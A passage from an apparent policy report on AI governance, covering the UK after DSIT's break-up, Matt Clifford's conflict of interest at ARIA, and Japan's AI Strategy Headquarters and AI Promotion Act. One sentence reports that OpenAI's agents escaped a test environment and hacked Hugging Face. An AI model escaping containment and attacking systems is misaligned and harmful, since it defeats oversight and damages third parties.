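In a review one year after publication, the government counted about three quarters of the commitments as met. That figure is the government's assessment of its own work, and some commitments are much easier to meet than others. The government can name a Growth Zone in a day, but a large data centre takes years to build.

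Six months after that review, the department that had carried out the plan no longer existed. BIST is now responsible for the Growth Zones and research computing, and the Cabinet Office for the use of AI in public services. Narayan is the main link between them. The change also delayed work. One consultant who works with the government told Ball he did not expect to get anything done before September or October. On 6 August the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, said ministers still had not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

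### Advisers with interests in the industry

Clifford's business interests drew criticism while he advised the government. Entrepreneur First invests in technology start-ups, including AI companies, and the action plan recommended public support for that industry. The government said it could manage such conflicts, much as the White House argued when it gave David Sacks his ethics waivers.

The argument resumed in September 2026, more than a year after Clifford had left Downing Street, this time over ARIA. Anthropic announced on 2 September that it had hired him, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. Two days later, Onwurah wrote to Narayan and called this a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA spends public money on research, much of it related to AI, and she asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from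 reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal, in which a person stays out of particular decisions.

Clifford resigned on 6 September but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The science minister, McDonald (2026), gave the government's account in a reply to Onwurah. Officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. For his last two months, the government also banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

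McDonald was confident in these measures but also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. Onwurah's argument was stronger. Recusal works when a conflict affects a few decisions, but a large share of ARIA's work could affect an AI company, so its chair would have had to withdraw often. The ban on partnerships also meant that ARIA gave up possible projects because of its chair's other job.

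Burnham will face the same problem when choosing the next adviser. People who know the most advanced models well have usually worked for or invested in the companies that build them. Ha Jung-woo, for example, went from Naver to the Korean president's office. One way around this is to promote someone from the government's own technical staff, as with Leung's appointment.

### Answering to Parliament

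Unlike the AI minister, an adviser has no duty to answer questions in Parliament, although committees can invite one to give evidence. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah also asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face. On 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons about that summer's incidents, including one that the AI Security Institute had reported about its own work.

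Later that month Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked about the government's approach to regulation. Byrne seemed to believe that Narayan had written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject, but Narayan (2026) replied that he had instead published an article in The Times. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration and agreed to meet the committee in October. The reply committed him to very little, but Byrne had a minister he could question further.

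The end of DSIT has made this scrutiny harder to organise. Byrne's committee now covers BIST. Onwurah's committee, which had followed AI policy most closely, lost its department, and its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The AI Taskforce and the AI Security Institute are in the Cabinet Office, which a different committee has traditionally covered. Narayan may therefore have to answer to several committees, none responsible for AI policy as a whole.

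No committee has yet reached a finding on who leads AI policy under the new arrangement. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee doubted whether DSIT had enough authority over other departments to spread AI through the public sector, which is an argument for moving that job to the Cabinet Office. Onwurah's committee questioned think tanks, scientists and start-up representatives about the break-up on 15 September 2026. As of 24 September, the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) included the transcripts and a joint letter from the three senior ministers, but no conclusions.

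## Japan: a cabinet headquarters created by law

Japan has given AI policy to the AI Strategy Headquarters, a committee of the prime minister and every other member of the Cabinet. South Korea's senior secretary, by contrast, is a single aide. The closest Korean counterpart to the Headquarters is the National AI Strategy Council, which the president chairs. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 created the Headquarters, so only another act of the Diet, Japan's parliament, could abolish it.

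### From outside experts to ministers

From May 2023 the government took much of its advice on AI from the AI Strategy Council, a group of outside experts chaired by University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo. The council discussed AI's risks and how to support Japanese developers, and a study group under it did preparatory work for the Act. But the council had no statutory basis and could not bind ministries. To coordinate their work, the ministries agreed in December 2024 to hold a joint meeting of senior officials, according to the Cabinet Office's notice.

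The upper house passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The chapter on the Headquarters took effect on 1 September. From then on, ministers with their own departments were at the centre of AI policy. The experts moved to a panel that advises the Headquarters. Matsuo chairs this panel too, so the advice probably changed less than the standing of the people who receive it.

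### What the Act gives the Headquarters

Articles 19 to 28 of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025, English text) deal with the Headquarters. Article 19 places it under the Cabinet. Article 20 makes it responsible for drafting a national plan for AI, the AI Basic Plan, and promoting its implementation, as well as for proposing other important measures and for "overall coordination".

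Under Article 22, the prime minister chairs the Headquarters and directs its staff. Article 23 makes the chief cabinet secretary (the prime minister's main coordinator and spokesperson) and the minister for AI strategy the two deputies. All other ministers are members under Article 24. Unlike the Korean council, the Headquarters has no members from outside government.

Article 25 lets the Headquarters request documents, opinions, explanations and other cooperation from the heads of ministries, local governments and several kinds of public corporation. It can also ask anyone else, including a company, if it finds this "particularly necessary". The Act sets no penalty for refusing. This hardly matters for ministries, because their ministers sit in the Headquarters and the prime minister can dismiss them, but it matters more for local governments, whose governors and mayors answer to their own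 voters.

The Headquarters doesn't control funding either. Article 10 requires the government to take the necessary legislative and financial measures but doesn't specify an amount. Each ministry therefore still has to negotiate its AI spending with the finance ministry, and the Diet votes on the budget.

### The minister, the secretariat and the panel

A committee of the whole Cabinet cannot do much daily work, so most of that work falls to the minister for AI strategy. Three people have held the post since the Headquarters began.

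| Date | Prime minister | Minister for AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Shigeru Ishiba | Minoru Kiuchi |
| 19 December 2025 | Sanae Takaichi | Kimi Onoda |
| Since 17 September 2026 | Sanae Takaichi | Toshiharu Furukawa |

Furukawa is a surgeon and lawyer who has sat in the upper house since 2007. He is also the digital minister, and his other responsibilities include science, space, the oceans, cybersecurity, intellectual property and a new brief for content industries, according to an announcement by his law firm, TMI Associates. Takaichi said at a press conference on 17 September that she combined the digital and AI posts because nobody could discuss digital reform of government without AI. The combination gives Furukawa more staff and a wider remit, but he has to divide his time between AI and his other responsibilities. As a minister, he attends Cabinet and answers questions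 in the Diet.

Under Article 26, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister on subjects that cross ministries, is the Headquarters' secretariat. An AI policy office within the Cabinet Office's science, technology and innovation secretariat drafts the plans and papers. On the day of its first meeting, the Headquarters set up a council of senior officials, chaired by the AI minister. The Headquarters' decision lists members from bodies as varied as the National Police Agency, the competition authority and the Imperial Household Agency. The council does much the same job as the joint meeting of 2024, but it operates under a cabinet order made for the Headquarters, while the joint meeting was based on an agreement among officials.

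Sixteen members attended the expert panel's first meeting on 19 September 2025, according to the panel's minutes. They included a law professor, partners at law firms, senior staff from Sony and NEC, a co-founder of the start-up Sakana AI, and Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute. The panel advises the Headquarters but has no vote in it. Some members work for companies that could gain from the policies the panel discusses. Critics in the United Kingdom made a similar complaint about Matt Clifford.

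### The first Basic Plan

Work on the plan began at the Headquarters' first meeting, on 12 September 2025. Ishiba told Kiuchi to draft it around four aims: using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it. Kiuchi asked the ministries for proposals and promised to review the plan at least once a year. The meeting lasted 20 minutes. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, most ministers only described what their own departments were doing, but Seiichiro Murakami, the internal affairs minister, mentioned fears that people could lose control of AI and called for a careful study of other countries' strategies.

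The longer discussions took place in the expert panel, which met for an hour and 40 minutes a week later. In October Takaichi became prime minister and Onoda took over the AI brief, but the work continued. The secretariat produced an outline. In comments dated 27 November, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group led by Rakuten's founder Hiroshi Mikitani, said the outline lacked a sense of crisis. It wanted the government to say that Japan had lost the competition in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI as well. It also asked for complete sentences in place of clipped phrases, which it said left too much room for interpretation. The request was fair, because a ministry can more easily avoid a task when the plan doesn't say who has to do what.

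The panel met again on 5 December. On 19 December the Headquarters adopted the draft plan and a set of guidelines without changes in a ten-minute meeting, according to its minutes. Ministries had evidently settled their differences beforehand, as is usual in Japanese government. Article 18 then required the prime minister to seek a cabinet decision, and the Cabinet approved the plan on 23 December. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), the government warned in the plan that Japan trailed even countries with smaller economies in AI development and that the gap was growing each year.

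The cabinet decision matters most for the ministries. The Cabinet decides unanimously, so a minister who cannot accept a decision is expected to resign. Under the Cabinet Act, the prime minister also directs ministries according to policies the Cabinet has agreed. Most of the other steps rely on persuasion or on someone else's power.

| Step | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of the Basic Plan | Headquarters | None until the Cabinet approves it |
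| Basic Plan | Cabinet | Binds all ministers, but not companies or courts |
| Request for documents or help | Headquarters | No penalty for refusing |
| Money for the plan | Finance ministry, Cabinet and Diet | Binding once the Diet passes the budget |
| Guidelines and advice to companies | Government | No penalty for ignoring them |

### A second plan and a second coordinating body

The first plan lasted about half a year. On the day the Headquarters adopted it, Takaichi told Onoda to expand it by the summer with a roadmap for public and private investment. The roadmap was to cover investment targets, regulatory reform, training and data. Five working groups met on these subjects in February and March 2026, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper.

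The draft revision came out in June. It gave more attention to cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The government allowed less than a week for public comment. On 23 June, the Japan Association of New Economy objected that companies couldn't respond properly in that time and asked for about a month. The complaint is convincing because the plan depends on companies adopting AI and investing in it. The government cannot order them to do so, which gives it more reason than most governments to hear from them first.

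On 10 July the Headquarters approved the draft of the second plan at its fifth meeting. According to the Japanese prime minister's office, Takaichi told Onoda to develop strategies for AI in individual fields and to negotiate with other countries to bring an AI summit to Japan. She assigned robotics and other "physical AI" to Ryosei Akazawa, the economy and industry minister. The Headquarters can be useful in this way because it lets the prime minister assign work to several departments in one sitting, in front of all the ministers whose help the work requires.

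But on 20 October 2026 the Cabinet set up another body with a similar job, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, which replaced a digital reform council from 2023. It reviews regulations, considers AI and digital infrastructure, and promotes the use of AI across society. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, had said in July that the council would strengthen the "control tower" for this work. Eight ministers hold its 13 ministerial seats, and Furukawa holds three of them. Its secretariat is the Digital Agency, not the Cabinet Office.

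The two bodies' work overlaps. At the new council's first meeting, on 22 October, Kihara asked Furukawa to review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the AI Safety Institute, according to the prime minister's office. Four days later, the Headquarters' expert panel discussed a working group that was about to examine amendments to the same act. Furukawa and the chief cabinet secretary sit in both bodies, and Matsuo, who chairs the expert panel, is also a member of the new council. This shared membership should limit contradictions for now. If the next reshuffle gives the AI and digital briefs to different ministers, the overlap might cause disputes.

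Outside experts at the new council's first meeting called for a clear "control tower" for regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). In a paper for the expert panel on 26 October, Murakami of the AI Safety Institute asked the government to give effective authority to the body that coordinates ministries, as the same news site reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The Act already makes overall coordination one of the Headquarters' tasks, so this request, 13 months after the Headquarters started, suggests that a legal mandate and having the prime minister as chair have not been enough in practice.

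### Companies and the case for a weak law

The Act places few obligations on companies. Article 7 requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines, and Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. The government has said it expects the Act to cover foreign companies too, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The Act contains no fines or other penalties, requires no licence or safety test, and gives no official the power to take a model off the market.

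Officials can still apply public pressure. In January 2026 Onoda said the Cabinet Office had asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and that the government would consider legal measures if nothing improved. Such requests are probably much more effective with large companies that care about their reputation in Japan than with small or anonymous developers.

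In early 2024 the government signalled support for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* calls the law that followed "innovation-first". Critics argue that because the law imposes duties without penalties, the government depends on companies' goodwill, especially when the most advanced models come from abroad and their developers have few ties to Japanese ministries.

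In its one-page outline of the Act, the government argued that Japan was behind in developing and using AI, that many citizens were worried about it, and that a new law should work alongside existing ones. Laws on crime, privacy and copyright already carry penalties, whether or not the offender used AI. At the Headquarters' first meeting, Kiuchi read out a statement from the minister responsible for the police about someone who had used AI to create ransomware. The police dealt with the case under existing law.

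Ishiba also made an economic argument for encouraging use first. He told the Headquarters that if Japan applied AI to its own problems, the technology would improve and companies would develop more of it in Japan. Adoption was low to begin with. In a July 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers, which the Cabinet Office presented to the expert panel, 46.8% of those in information and communications said their workplace was using or testing generative AI. The figure was 25.6% in public administration and 8.9% in health and social care. Because the survey predates the Headquarters, it can only serve as a baseline for judging the policy.

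If Japanese offices mainly use foreign models, much of the benefit goes to foreign developers, which weakens Ishiba's argument. Yoshimasa Hayashi, Murakami's successor as internal affairs minister, warned the Headquarters in December 2025 against relying too heavily on foreign models.

Existing laws also work better after harm has occurred than before. The police can arrest someone who writes ransomware with AI, but no criminal statute lets the government examine a powerful model before its release. Takaichi partly accepted this point in July 2026, when she said her government would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI.

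The panel's working group on the law has seven members, including the legal scholar George Shishido. It is considering whether existing laws can handle misuse or unexpected behaviour of powerful AI that seriously endangers people's lives. It planned its first meeting for 28 October. The government has kept its original order of priorities, however. Kihara wants proposals for spreading AI and reforming regulations by the end of December, but has left strengthening AI governance until after the new year. The third Basic Plan is due around June 2027.
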